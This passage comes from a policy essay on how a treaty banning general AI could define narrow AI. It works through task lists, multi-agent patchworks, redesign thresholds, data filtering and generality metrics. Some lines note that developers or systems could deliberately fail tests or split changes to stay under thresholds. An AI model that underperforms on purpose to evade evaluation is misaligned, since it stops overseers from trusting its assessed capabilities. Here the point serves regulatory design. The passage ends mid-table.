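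The entries also overlap. The longest list counts "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as different tasks, so a model that only gave economic advice would use two of its five permitted tasks. Merging such entries helps until they become too broad. If "analysing data" were one task, a model could do credit scoring, astronomy and military intelligence while using only one of its five.

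The treaty would also have to say how well a system must do a task before the task counts. Uuk and colleagues point out that a simple autocomplete program could in theory finish a complex report, though very badly. A performance threshold would exclude it, but they warn that developers might then make their systems fail some tests on purpose. A general model could be classed as narrow this way if it kept the number of tasks it passes below the treaty's limit.

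A task list would also have open texture, because work changes in ways its drafters can't foresee. O*NET's *What's New?* page records emerging tasks for 49 occupations in the August 2026 release alone. If a treaty counts only listed tasks, a system that does a hundred new tasks but no listed ones would score zero and be classed as narrow.

### A closed list of permitted tasks

Drafters could avoid that result by listing the permitted tasks in the treaty and exempting only systems that do one of them and nothing else. Unlisted tasks would stay outside the exemption until the parties added them. European law treats food additives similarly. Manufacturers may use only those on an official list, under the conditions stated there.

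The list could have hundreds of entries, because its length no longer measures how broad any one system is. But each system would have to stay within one entry or a combination the treaty names. Otherwise a general model that could do everything on the list would qualify for the exemption.

This seems better than a numerical limit. Developers could no longer choose the description that suits them, and governments would argue about the breadth of each entry before anyone built a system to exploit it. Each entry would have to be worded narrowly, since "medical research" would allow almost anything. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prefer specialised systems partly because people can specify what such a system should do. A good entry would therefore specify the system's inputs and outputs. For example, a protein model takes a sequence of amino acids and returns the positions of atoms, and a chess program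 takes a position and returns a legal move. Neither can be used for legal advice, because neither accepts legal questions as input.

Translation is much harder to list, because both the input and the output are free text. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report on how advanced AI might develop, Drexler (2019) uses translation as an example of a service that is safe even at a superintelligent level, since the job begins and ends with text. Drexler also says that a translator could benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. A model with that knowledge may be a general model that somebody has told to translate, much like the tax assistant that only discusses tax. The entry would therefore have to restrict the model as well as the product. If drafters could not do that, they might have to leave translation off the list, and many people would lose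 a useful tool.

The closed list would also delay harmless inventions. Someone who built a model to predict avalanches would have to wait for the parties to approve that task. Uuk and colleagues expect that even updating an ordinary list of tasks would need specialised staff. Supporters of a ban will probably accept the delay, since a government can correct a wrongful exclusion later. Companies that make narrow tools have good reason to object, particularly if the approving body meets once a year.

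### When many narrow systems make a general one

Every method so far assumes that an inspector knows where one system ends and the next begins. Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues wrote in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) that one AI system could write a bedtime story and another could beat any human at Go, but that no single system could do both. A programmer could put the two behind one chat window, with a small program that passes each request to the right one, and the resulting product would do both. With a few hundred more specialist systems, it might do most of what a general model does, and each part could be on the permitted list.

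Drexler's report is largely about this possibility, which he calls comprehensive AI services. He pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile that covers part of it, with broader services as larger tiles. When no tile covers a task, a service that develops new services can make one that does. Drexler concludes that a broad, extensible and integrated set of services "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence". The size of the tiles does not determine how much of the space they cover together, so a treaty that limits the breadth of each service does not limit the breadth of the whole set.

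Karnofsky defines PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) as AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. The definition doesn't depend on the number of systems, since PASTA may be "either a single system or a collection of systems". Some AIs might write papers, others might design experiments or check for errors, and "manager" AIs would assign the work. Karnofsky thinks PASTA could lead to explosive scientific progress or to weapons capable of wiping out humanity, and that it might be narrower than AGI.

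Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to build such collections. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents, partly because cheap specialists are good enough for most jobs. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. The first receives the request and sends the second to find news and company filings, the third extracts the figures, the fourth runs the analysis, and the first writes the summary.

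Whether a ban should cover collections depends on why general AI is dangerous. Drexler presents services as an alternative to a single powerful agent with its own goals. Each service does a bounded job, and people decide what to ask for. He accepts that services would also bring serious risks, including help for bad actors, but on his view a ban might reasonably exempt collections. If the worry is what AI could do, as it is for Karnofsky, a collection that can design a bioweapon is as bad as a single model that can. Most of the drafts and bills define superintelligence by its abilities, so their sponsors ought to want collections included.

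The treaty would then need a definition of "system" that covers them and still permits ordinary software. Counting everything behind one interface, or everything from one company, as a single system would be far too broad. El-Mhamdi and colleagues already describe Microsoft 365, which combines email, documents, spreadsheets and much else, as a general system, and a phone with its apps would be another.

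Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people might recognise a patchwork AGI when a group of programs routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains. But a person with a spreadsheet and a word processor can also produce a report that neither program could produce alone. In that case, the person coordinates the work. A workable definition might therefore treat several programs as one system when software divides the work among them and combines the results, without a person choosing the steps. The inspector would then count the tasks that the whole group can do.

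A traditional office suite passes this test because its user decides when to open the spreadsheet and where to paste the chart. If the suite includes an AI assistant that operates the other programs, it becomes one system, which seems right. A hospital program that sends each scan to one of twenty specialised models would also be one system, but a single entry for reading medical scans could cover it. The financial agents would be one system with one rather broad task. Adding agents for law, chemistry and programming would bring back the question of how many domains are enough, because the definition settles only what to count.

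It also has a loophole. A company could pay clerks to approve each step and then say that people did the coordinating. Tomašev and colleagues sensibly address this by looking at who sets the objectives. They still count a system as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if its AI agents set the objectives and hire people only for narrow jobs.

No definition of "system" deals well with a collection of AI agents that nobody owns. Agents from different companies can already find and use one another's skills through shared communication standards, and Tomašev and colleagues think general abilities might emerge from such a network without anyone noticing at first. Each agent could still be legally narrow. A government could regulate the standards or the software that distributes work among the agents, but it would have no developer to charge with building a general system.

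### Lawyers use vague words every day

The best reply is that law has never needed perfectly precise words. Courts decide what counts as reasonable care or dangerous driving without solving the sorites paradox, and most cases never reach them because the answer is obvious. Hart did not think that open texture made rules useless. A rule about vehicles clearly covers cars, even if people disagree about whether it covers roller skates.

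The reply holds at both extremes. Chess programs and AlphaFold are narrow by any sensible count. The leading language models are general by every count except those that treat text chat or next-word prediction as a single task. A judge should reject those counts as quickly as the claim that surgeons and plumbers both do the single task of moving their hands. A ban aimed at the leading models could therefore work even if "a few" were left quite vague.

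The case for leaving "a few" undefined is less convincing for systems that are neither clearly narrow nor clearly general. A biology model that reads papers, designs proteins, plans experiments and interprets the results could reasonably be counted as doing one task or forty. Courts make words like "reasonable" workable by deciding thousands of similar cases, usually after the harm has happened. The people applying an AI treaty would have few cases to learn from and would need to decide before a system was trained. Criminal penalties would also require a more precise definition than a duty of care does.

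Uuk and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which European start-ups had to say whether their products were general-purpose AI under an early draft of the EU's law. Forty-five percent said yes, and only 13 percent were unsure. This confidence gives the lawyers little support, because the draft had no clear criteria and a regulator might have disagreed with the firms' answers. Uuk and colleagues thought the draft might cover even linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. The firms also had much less to gain from a particular answer than they would under a ban, which would give developers a strong reason to build borderline systems and call them narrow.

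## What counts as a significant redesign?

The redesign condition has no agreed unit of measurement either. Aguirre, Goertzel, and Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the work only in words. A drafter could measure it in at least seven ways: by computing power, data, money, human labour, expertise, elapsed time, or changes to the architecture (the layout of the system's network). The same redesign can be significant by one of these measures and minor by another.

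### One modification, seven yardsticks

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could retrain other models without human help. Each agent was given a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, and had ten hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip, to raise the model's score on a test. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 retrained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to write computer programs. The agent found its own training data, cut the data down after a first attempt ran out of time, and fixed a software fault. Gemma solved none of 20 problems from HumanEval, a standard programming test, before the retraining and 37.3 percent of 150 problems after it.

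| Yardstick | What the Gemma run took |
|---|---|
| Compute | Less than ten hours on one chip, roughly 0.01 percent of Gemma's original training |
| Data | 30,000 examples in the final round |
| Money | $4.62 for the agent and up to about $30 for the chip |
| Human labour | None during the run |
| Expertise | A machine-learning engineer's, which the agent supplied |
| Elapsed time | 9 hours 20 minutes |
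| Architecture | No redesign of the network |

The compute figure is a rough calculation based on the 4 trillion tokens (fragments of text) that Google used to train Gemma. This change is trivial by six of the yardsticks but not by expertise, because a few years ago the job would have needed a trained engineer.

Whether a redesign counts as significant can depend on whether it is measured by compute or by labour. In 2023 OpenAI fine-tuned a model to check each step of a mathematical solution. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated that the fine-tuning took about 0.001 percent of the original training compute. But people first had to label 800,000 steps of reasoning, which at five seconds a step comes to more than 1,100 hours. The project would not count as a major redesign under a rule based on compute,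 but it might under a rule based on labour.

Architecture is probably the worst of the seven measures. It implies that MuZero needs no redesign to move from Go to chess, only fresh training. Measuring compute gives the right result for MuZero, but it is a poor guide to how much a system has changed. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents each retrained a model with up to 1,000 hours of chip time. People rated the models slightly lower when the agents had used more compute, but the correlation was −0.21, which with ten agents is close to no relationship. People preferred one agent's model, which took 19 hours, to two that took about 1,000 hours each.

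### From a new instruction to a new model

Davidson and colleagues tried to measure all kinds of improvement on one scale, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose developers train a model with compute *C* and then improve it with little extra compute. If they would have needed compute *C′* to reach the same score without the improvement, the gain is *C′*/*C*. For example, researchers fine-tuned a fairly small model, Toolformer, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain was therefore more than 20, and the fine-tuning used only about 0.1 percent of the original training compute.

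The team estimated the gains from other researchers' published results and ran no experiments. Most of the techniques surveyed gave a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. The team had little confidence in any single estimate, and many of the gains applied to only one kind of test. For instance, training GPT-3 to follow instructions gave a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests.

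The cheapest adaptation is a new instruction, which needs no training. Telling a model to work through a problem step by step produced a gain above 9 on many tests, though the longer answers cost about ten times as much to produce. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) compared two ways of getting a small model to use software tools. On two of the measures, rewriting the tools' descriptions to suit the model worked better than fine-tuning it on up to 5,000 examples.

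Putting a few solved examples in the prompt also needs no training. Davidson and colleagues estimate its gain at more than 26 on one set of language tests. In PostTrainBench, solved examples raised the average HumanEval score of the four base models from 12.8 to 31.5 percent. Much of the ability that the agents seemed to add through training was therefore probably there already, which casts some doubt on the Gemma run.

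Scaffolding is the next kind of redesign, and AI can now write it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a small model's accuracy rose by 31 percentage points with scaffolding written by a stronger model, and by 17 with scaffolding it wrote itself. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) automatically improved the scaffolding of an agent that retrains models. On PostTrainBench, the retrained models' average score rose from 35.7 to 42.3, with the same Claude model running the agent both times. Scaffolding may matter less in future. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesizes that developers now train planning and error recovery into the models themselves. If so, much of the redesign is done before a buyer gets the model.

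In fine-tuning, developers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of added ones, as Claude did with Gemma. *Glasseek* (2026) turned a general model with 9 billion weights into a research assistant that searches the web, using about 1,776 chip-hours, which would cost around $5,000 at the H100 rental prices Rank and colleagues use. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) shows how much chip time depends on the method. Its developers spent 327 chip-hours on several stages that taught existing models Cantonese, then 1,697 on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well.

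Companies also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, and its share of training costs has grown. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent $294,000 on it for its R1 model, about 5 percent of the roughly $6 million it spent on the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the electronics company Xiaomi reports spending $2.6 million on the same stage for its largest model, raising the model's score on a programming test from 58.4 to 72.6. The model's size and training data suggest that the original training cost very roughly $10 million at $2 per chip-hour, so this adaptation may have added a quarter to the cost.

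By definition, fully retraining a model costs as much as training the original. *Olmo 3* (2025), from an open project that publishes its accounts, puts the cost of training a medium-sized model at $2.75 million. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for GPT-4's compute.

| Adaptation | Share of original training compute | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| New instruction | None | Above 9 for "step by step" |
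| Examples in the prompt | None | Above 26 on one set of tests |
| Tools and scaffolding | None, or about 0.1 percent if the model needs fine-tuning to use them | Above 20 for Toolformer |
| Fine-tuning | Usually under 1 percent, occasionally about 10 | From nothing to the thousands, depending on the test |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | About 5 percent for R1, perhaps 25 for MiMo | About 10, by Epoch AI's estimate below |
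| Full retraining | 100 percent | Not applicable |

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, is a newer measurement of the compute-equivalent gain. Epoch AI plotted the test scores of OpenAI's ordinary models against their training compute, then estimated from the trend how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first reasoning model. On a test of graduate-level science, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across several tests and models, the gain was around 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100, and the reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to the compute. About half of the gain came from letting the model think for longer when it answers. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from.

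PostTrainBench measures low-budget adaptation more directly, by recording the score reached on a fixed budget. When Rank and colleagues published it in March 2026, the models trained by the best agent averaged 23.2 percent, against 51.1 percent for the versions that the original companies had trained to follow instructions. Agents did much better with a narrow target. One agent, training Gemma only to call software functions correctly, got it to 89 percent on that test, while Google's own version, trained for many tasks at once, scored 67 percent.

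All of this evidence concerns models that already had broad training. It shows that adapting them takes few resources, but provides very little information about adapting AlphaFold.

### Why the condition suited older systems better

Engineers used to write a program's knowledge of its task into the code. A traditional chess program contained rules for moving the pieces and formulas for judging a position, and hardly any of this was useful for translation. To build a translator, the engineers had to start again, which was a lot of work by any measure. At that time, the effort needed to redesign a system for a new task was a good sign of how narrow the system was.

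Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, broke this connection. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) say that pretraining gives models capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and that later training only brings them out in a form people can use. The effort needed to adapt a model to a task then depends mostly on how usable the relevant ability already is. Training for one purpose can also bring out abilities useful for another. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), researchers trained a model on 363 long office tasks, none of which involved software engineering, and its score on a software engineering test went up.

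The condition also needs to define "other tasks." In PostTrainBench, ten hours of post-training raised models' scores from 1.5 to 75.9 percent on function calling but only from 1.7 to 5 percent on competition mathematics. A system may therefore need little redesign for some tasks and a lot for others. Drafters would have to say which tasks matter, or a developer will pick the ones that need the most redesign as proof that its system is narrow.

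Some weak models also don't count as narrow under the redesign condition. Adapting Gemma-3-4B to a new task costs about $35, so it isn't narrow, but nobody thinks it is close to AGI. A ban that permitted only narrow AI would outlaw it and thousands of similar models. It would be better to prohibit AGI directly and apply the redesign condition only to systems whose developers claim the exemption for narrow AI.

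### A threshold that moves

Suppose the treaty sets the threshold at 10 percent of the original training compute (the European Union uses a third for a related purpose). A system qualifies as narrow if making it general would take more than that, and its owner may make smaller changes without asking anyone. In theory this works, because no single unreported change could make an approved system general.

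Raising the threshold for a significant redesign makes it harder for a system to qualify as narrow, but it also lets owners make bigger changes unsupervised. A cautious treaty would therefore need two thresholds, a high one for qualifying as narrow and a much lower one for reporting changes. The gap between them would also allow for mistakes in the first, which depends on an estimate of work that nobody has done yet.

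That estimate goes out of date quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9 on PostTrainBench, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1. By November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0 for its own team of cooperating agents. All of them had the same ten hours on one chip, so the scores rose because the agents had become better at engineering. If a treaty had defined significant redesign as a month of expert labour, some systems that were narrow in 2025 would have stopped counting as narrow by the end of 2026, even though nobody had changed them.

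Compute is a steadier measure than labour, but its meaning also changes over time, because better methods reach the same ability with less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, which put the improvement at roughly three to four times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a far higher figure by looking only at the most efficient model to reach each level of ability. After three years, a fixed amount of compute would go 27 times as far at the lowest rate and 216,000 times as far at the highest. These rates describe whole models, and adaptation may improve at a different pace, but a fixed threshold would become too generous at any of them.

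Meanwhile, companies are choosing to spend more on the later stages of training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises with the total budget. A rule based on shares would therefore catch more of what the largest developers do and less of what a small group needs to do to obtain a given ability, which is the opposite of what a ban should do.

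Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", meaning that protective measures should begin below the level of capability known to be dangerous. A treaty could include a similar buffer by basing its threshold on how cheaply people could make a system general with the methods expected in, say, three years. This is sensible, but the estimates above differ by a factor of 8,000 over that period, so the size of the buffer would be largely a matter of judgment.

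### General models sold as narrow products

A company can make a general model look narrow by controlling what reaches it. Davidson and colleagues mention Klarity, a firm that uses adapted AI to help automate accounting. If such a product shows customers only a page for uploading invoices, it does one task, even if the model behind it could do many others. It can be much harder to unlock than the tax assistant because the customer never sees the model's instructions, filters block every unrelated request, and the model runs on the company's own computers.

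The company could then argue that its product does need significant redesign, because a customer who wanted legal advice from the invoice page would have to break into the company's systems or build a new model. That is true for the customer, but an employee with the right password could lift the restriction in minutes. The redesign condition doesn't say who has to do the redesigning, and whether a product like this needs significant redesign depends on who that is.

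The treaty should measure the redesign effort required of whoever has the most access, usually the developer. A ban on AGI exists because of what the model could do, and the model is the same behind any interface. An interface's limits also don't restrict someone who steals the weights. Goertzel takes much the same view for scientific purposes, counting chatbots and other products built by putting a front end on a language model as the same kind of system as the model itself.

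The company has a point, because an invoice page does stop customers from misusing the model, and a law against misuse should take that into account. A drawback of the rule is that it would also ban every product built on a banned model, including the mundane and useful ones. Their makers could switch to smaller models that the treaty permits. Accounting software would probably survive the switch, though some products would get worse.

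### Does it help to leave knowledge out?

A developer might restrict the model itself, so that no hidden ability remains for anyone to switch back on. It can train a finished model to lose some of its knowledge, or remove the relevant text from the training data so that the model never learns it. Researchers have compared the two methods, mainly because they worry about open models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

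Leaving knowledge out of the training data lasts much longer than removing it afterwards. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained models on text with the medical passages removed. Their largest model was as poor at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with 7,000 times less compute. Restoring the medical knowledge took up to 13 times as much retraining as when they had removed it after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology with possible weapons uses out of the training data for models of 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models withstood retraining on as many as 300 million tokens, more than ten times better than the safeguards they tested that were added after training. Filtering did not make the models worse at unrelated tasks.

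In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model, at intervals throughout pretraining, to be bad at medicine. In their largest model, with about a billion weights, reversing this took 20 times as much retraining as reversing the filtering alone. When they instead filtered the text and removed medical ability later, reversal took only about 50% more retraining than with filtering alone.

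These are large improvements over a very low starting point. The models in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment resisted retraining on 300 million tokens, about 0.05 percent of the amount used to train them, though full restoration might take more. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model needed 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01 percent of its original training, to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical text. Under a threshold of 10 percent, or even 1 percent, none of these amounts of retraining would count as a significant redesign. Using larger models may not help, because Rathi and Radford found that they needed less retraining as a share of their original training.

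Filtering also has a more basic limit, which is that a model trained on everything except medicine is still general. O'Brien and colleagues' models could still read and reason, so they could use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. To make a system narrow through its data, a developer has to train it on one subject only. AlphaFold learned from protein sequences and structures, and has no language ability. Getting it to draft a contract would mean training a language model, probably at far more than AlphaFold's original cost, so the redesign condition works as intended in this case.

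The difficult cases are specialist systems that learn from text. A medical model has to read English, and English text contains much besides medicine. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents. A developer who claims the exemption for a text model would need to show what the model did not learn, and a list of its training documents could not prove that.

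### Small changes that add up

Two changes of 6 percent each would both fall below a 10 percent threshold, but together they might make a narrow system general. A developer could do this without trying to evade the rule, because good engineering often proceeds in small steps. The agents in *TrainExplorer*, for example, change only one component of the training in each round so that they can tell which change helped. Over many rounds, they raised the average score of their base models from 7.5 to 39.0.

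Davidson and colleagues give an older example from AlphaCode, DeepMind's program for solving coding problems. DeepMind made six changes to one version, which together raised the share of problems solved from 6.7 to 12.2 percent. The largest single gain was 3.8 points, and three of the six changes lowered the score slightly. A reviewer checking the changes one by one would not have found one that nearly doubled the score by itself.

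The natural remedy is to measure every change against the system as inspectors first approved it. The two changes then add up to 12 percent, and the developer has to apply again. A treaty should include this rule because it stops a single owner from splitting a large retraining into small ones. But a running total of compute leaves out changes that use no compute, and it assumes that effects grow in step with effort.

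*Humains-Junior* (2025) shows how badly that assumption can fail. It tested a small model on 500 factual questions with fine-tuning, scaffolding, both, and neither. Fine-tuning alone left the model's accuracy at 55.0 percent. Scaffolding alone raised it to 58.5 percent, which could have been chance, but the two together raised it to 72.7 percent. This is one experiment on one small model, but an inspector who tested each change separately would have approved both, and a ledger of training compute would not have recorded the scaffolding.

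The changes may also come from different people. If a developer fine-tunes a model and sells it, and a customer then adds the scaffolding, each can truthfully report one minor change. The treaty could make the last person to modify the model responsible for all the changes combined, but that person may have no record of the earlier ones, particularly with an open model that many people have modified.

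A developer could also try to reset the baseline. It might keep the product's name and replace the model underneath, or call each new version a new system. It could also train a new model on an old one's answers, as Microsoft did when it trained Orca on explanations from GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this cost about 2.5 percent as much as Orca's original training. The baseline would therefore have to apply to the model and everything descended from it, including models that share none of its weights but were trained on its output.

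Cumulative accounting can also be too strict. A weather service that retrains its forecasting model every month on new observations would eventually pass any limit on total compute, even though the model would still only forecast the weather. The service would then have to keep applying for permission to do routine maintenance.

These problems all arise because the accounts record effort rather than the new abilities that matter for the treaty. The running total can still be used to trigger a new test. Inspectors would retest the whole system, with its current scaffolding and tools, when the changes since the baseline reach a certain size, or after a fixed period if they haven't. The weather model would pass quickly, and the test would detect a combination like the one in *Humains-Junior*.

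Some companies' voluntary safety plans contain a version of this, but the practice is inconsistent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades such plans on whether the company commits to new tests as its models' effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grows, and on how the plan accounts for improvements made after training. One plan scored zero on the first criterion and 25 percent on the second, for a vague promise to take the uncertainty into account.

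## Can generality be measured by a test?

A retest can replace a running total of small changes only if inspectors have something to test for. Several researchers have tried to measure generality as a number. If one of their measures worked, a treaty could set a limit on it and drop the words "a few" and "significant". The number would have to be roughly the same whoever ran the test and still mean the same thing five years into the treaty.

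### A score across every possible environment

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as success across every environment a computer could simulate. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, so chess is one and a simulated stock market is another. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

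The sum covers all environments μ. V(π, μ) is agent π's expected reward in environment μ, scaled between 0 and 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so most of an agent's score comes from simple environments.

Counting tasks works badly, so it is a real advantage that this definition doesn't require anyone to list or count them. But a program's length depends on the programming language or, in the theory's terms, the reference machine. Suppose one machine can describe chess in 10 bits and translation in 20. (Real descriptions would be far longer, but only the difference in length affects the comparison.) Chess then has a weight of about one in a thousand and translation about one in a million, so a program that only plays chess scores a thousand times higher than one that only translates. On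 a machine with the two lengths swapped, the translation program scores a thousand times higher.

Mathematicians can often ignore the choice of machine, because switching changes every length by no more than a fixed number of bits. In this formula, those bits are in an exponent, so they can change the score greatly. Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved in 2015 that any computable agent can score as close to perfect as one likes on some reference machine. They also proved that the best possible agent on one machine can score close to zero on another. A treaty could name a machine, as the law names a voting age, but a different machine could change which systems rank above others, while a different voting age leaves the order of people by age unchanged.

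No one can calculate the score exactly either, because no algorithm finds the shortest program in every case. Legg and Joel Veness approximated it in 2011 by generating random short programs in a tiny programming language and testing agents on them. This method could rank some simple learning algorithms, but it is far from showing whether a model could run a chemistry laboratory.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that definitions like this one present a choice of values as a purely technical matter. This is a strong objection to using the definition in a ban. A world realistic enough to design a pathogen in takes a very long program to describe, so the formula gives it almost no weight.

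### Breadth and strength as separate numbers

José Hernández-Orallo, a Spanish researcher who specialises in evaluating AI, proposed a more practical measure with several colleagues in 2021. They sort tasks by difficulty, *h*, and plot ψ(*h*), the share of tasks at each difficulty that a system solves. A perfectly general system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, so its curve drops like a cliff. A specialist solves a few tasks at every difficulty, and its curve is low and flat. The formulas are

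capability = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

spread = √(2 ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h* − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

Suppose system A solves every task up to difficulty 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 and none above it, while system B solves half the tasks at every level. Both have a capability of 5, but A has a spread of 0 and B has a spread of 5, so A is far more general.

Scoring capability and generality separately could let a treaty forbid only systems that are high on both. The treaty would then permit adaptable but weak models like Gemma-3-4B, as well as narrow systems like AlphaFold.

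The raw numbers can mislead, however. A specialist that solves 1 percent of tasks at every level has a capability of 0.1 and a spread of about 1, which makes it five times as general as B by the formula, even though B solves half of all tasks. This happens because the results of a system that solves very little can't spread much. Dividing the spread by the capability puts the three systems in a sensible order (0 for A, 1 for B and about 10 for the specialist), but drafters would have to know to do it.

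The choice of difficulty scale is a more serious problem. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of reasoning tests, reports that a task's difficulty for people does not correlate with its difficulty for AI. A model that can prove theorems but miscounts the chairs in a photograph has an uneven, fairly flat curve and looks like a specialist if inspectors sort tasks by human difficulty, but it looks general if they sort by how often AI systems fail. Its developer would naturally argue for the human scale, although failing at tasks people find easy does not make a model that can do most scientific work any safer.

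### Grading AI against people

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, proposed a scheme that compares AI systems with people and gives each system two grades. The first is "narrow" or "general", and image generation counts as narrow. The second depends on the share of people the system outperforms. Cuéllar and colleagues summarise the thresholds as more than 50 percent for "competent", 90 for "expert", 99 for "virtuoso" and everybody for "superhuman". AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go champion, is superhuman at Go but not competent at anything else.

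A court could apply the percentiles if the treaty named the people to compare a system with. But the percentiles measure depth, or how well a system does a task, which a ban on general AI isn't meant to restrict. The DeepMind team did not specify which tasks a general system must do or what share of them, so its levels don't give a treaty the threshold for breadth that it needs.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores generality as a percentage. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides human cognition into ten domains taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model. Each domain is worth 10 percent, and a system that scores 100 percent is an AGI.

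| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to give priority to breadth. That choice is reasonable but hard to defend as the only one, and the totals depend heavily on it. If knowledge, literacy, mathematics and reasoning were worth 20 percent each and the other six domains shared the rest, GPT-5 would score 79 percent. If storing memories were worth 30 percent and the other nine shared the rest, it would score 44 percent. A developer whose model was near a legal limit could easily find a psychologist to argue for weights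 that would lower its score.

Another criticism is that the total is an average, so strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. Fares Fourati argued in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) that general intelligence should require adequate ability in all the domains, and that a score should penalise gaps. One way to do this is to use a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 would then score zero because it stores no long-term memories. The average is safer for a ban, because supporters would still want to stop a model that can do nearly everything except store long-term memories.

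A developer could easily evade the official threshold of 100 percent by leaving out hearing, which would cap the system's score at 90. The measure works better at the low end of the scale, which is the part that matters for a narrow AI exemption. A chess program and AlphaFold would both score close to zero, while even GPT-4 had points in six domains. A limit on the number of domains in which a system may score at all would therefore separate the clear cases. It would have trouble classifying a medical model that reads English, as every rule so far has.

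Inspectors might also disagree about the score. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but deliberately supply no fixed set of questions, and expect assessors to use the best tests available at the time. This makes cheating harder, because developers can't train on questions that nobody has written yet, but two inspectors could choose different questions and reach different totals.

### Measuring how quickly a system learns

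François Chollet, a French AI researcher then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that testing for skill mostly rewards preparation, because developers can buy skill at almost any one task with enough training data. Chollet proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how little a system needs in order to learn something new. In outline, each task adds to a system's score in proportion to

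difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

so a program that masters a strange game in ten attempts ranks above one that needs a million. This is probably the best idea of the lot for a treaty, because it joins the task condition to the redesign condition. It takes in the range of skills a system can acquire and also the cost of acquiring each one. Unfortunately Chollet defined these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter did, and nobody can compute them. Chollet therefore built a set of puzzles to stand in for the formula.

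The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version of the puzzles. It has 135 small games, played on a grid of coloured cells, which contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the aim. Ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation keeps it only if at least two of them finish. A system's score on a level is

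(moves a person needs / moves the system needs)²

with a cap a little above human level and more weight on later levels. If a person needs 10 moves and the system needs 100, it scores 1 percent for that level.

The total depends on how many moves a system uses as well as how many levels it finishes, so it is not a pass rate. A system could score 70 percent by finishing every level with about a fifth more moves than a person, or by matching people on most levels and failing the hardest. The first system can learn every game in the set, so a treaty should presumably classify it as more general.

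### How fast a threshold ages

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* shows that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic still scored below 1 percent in May. Scores then rose very quickly.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
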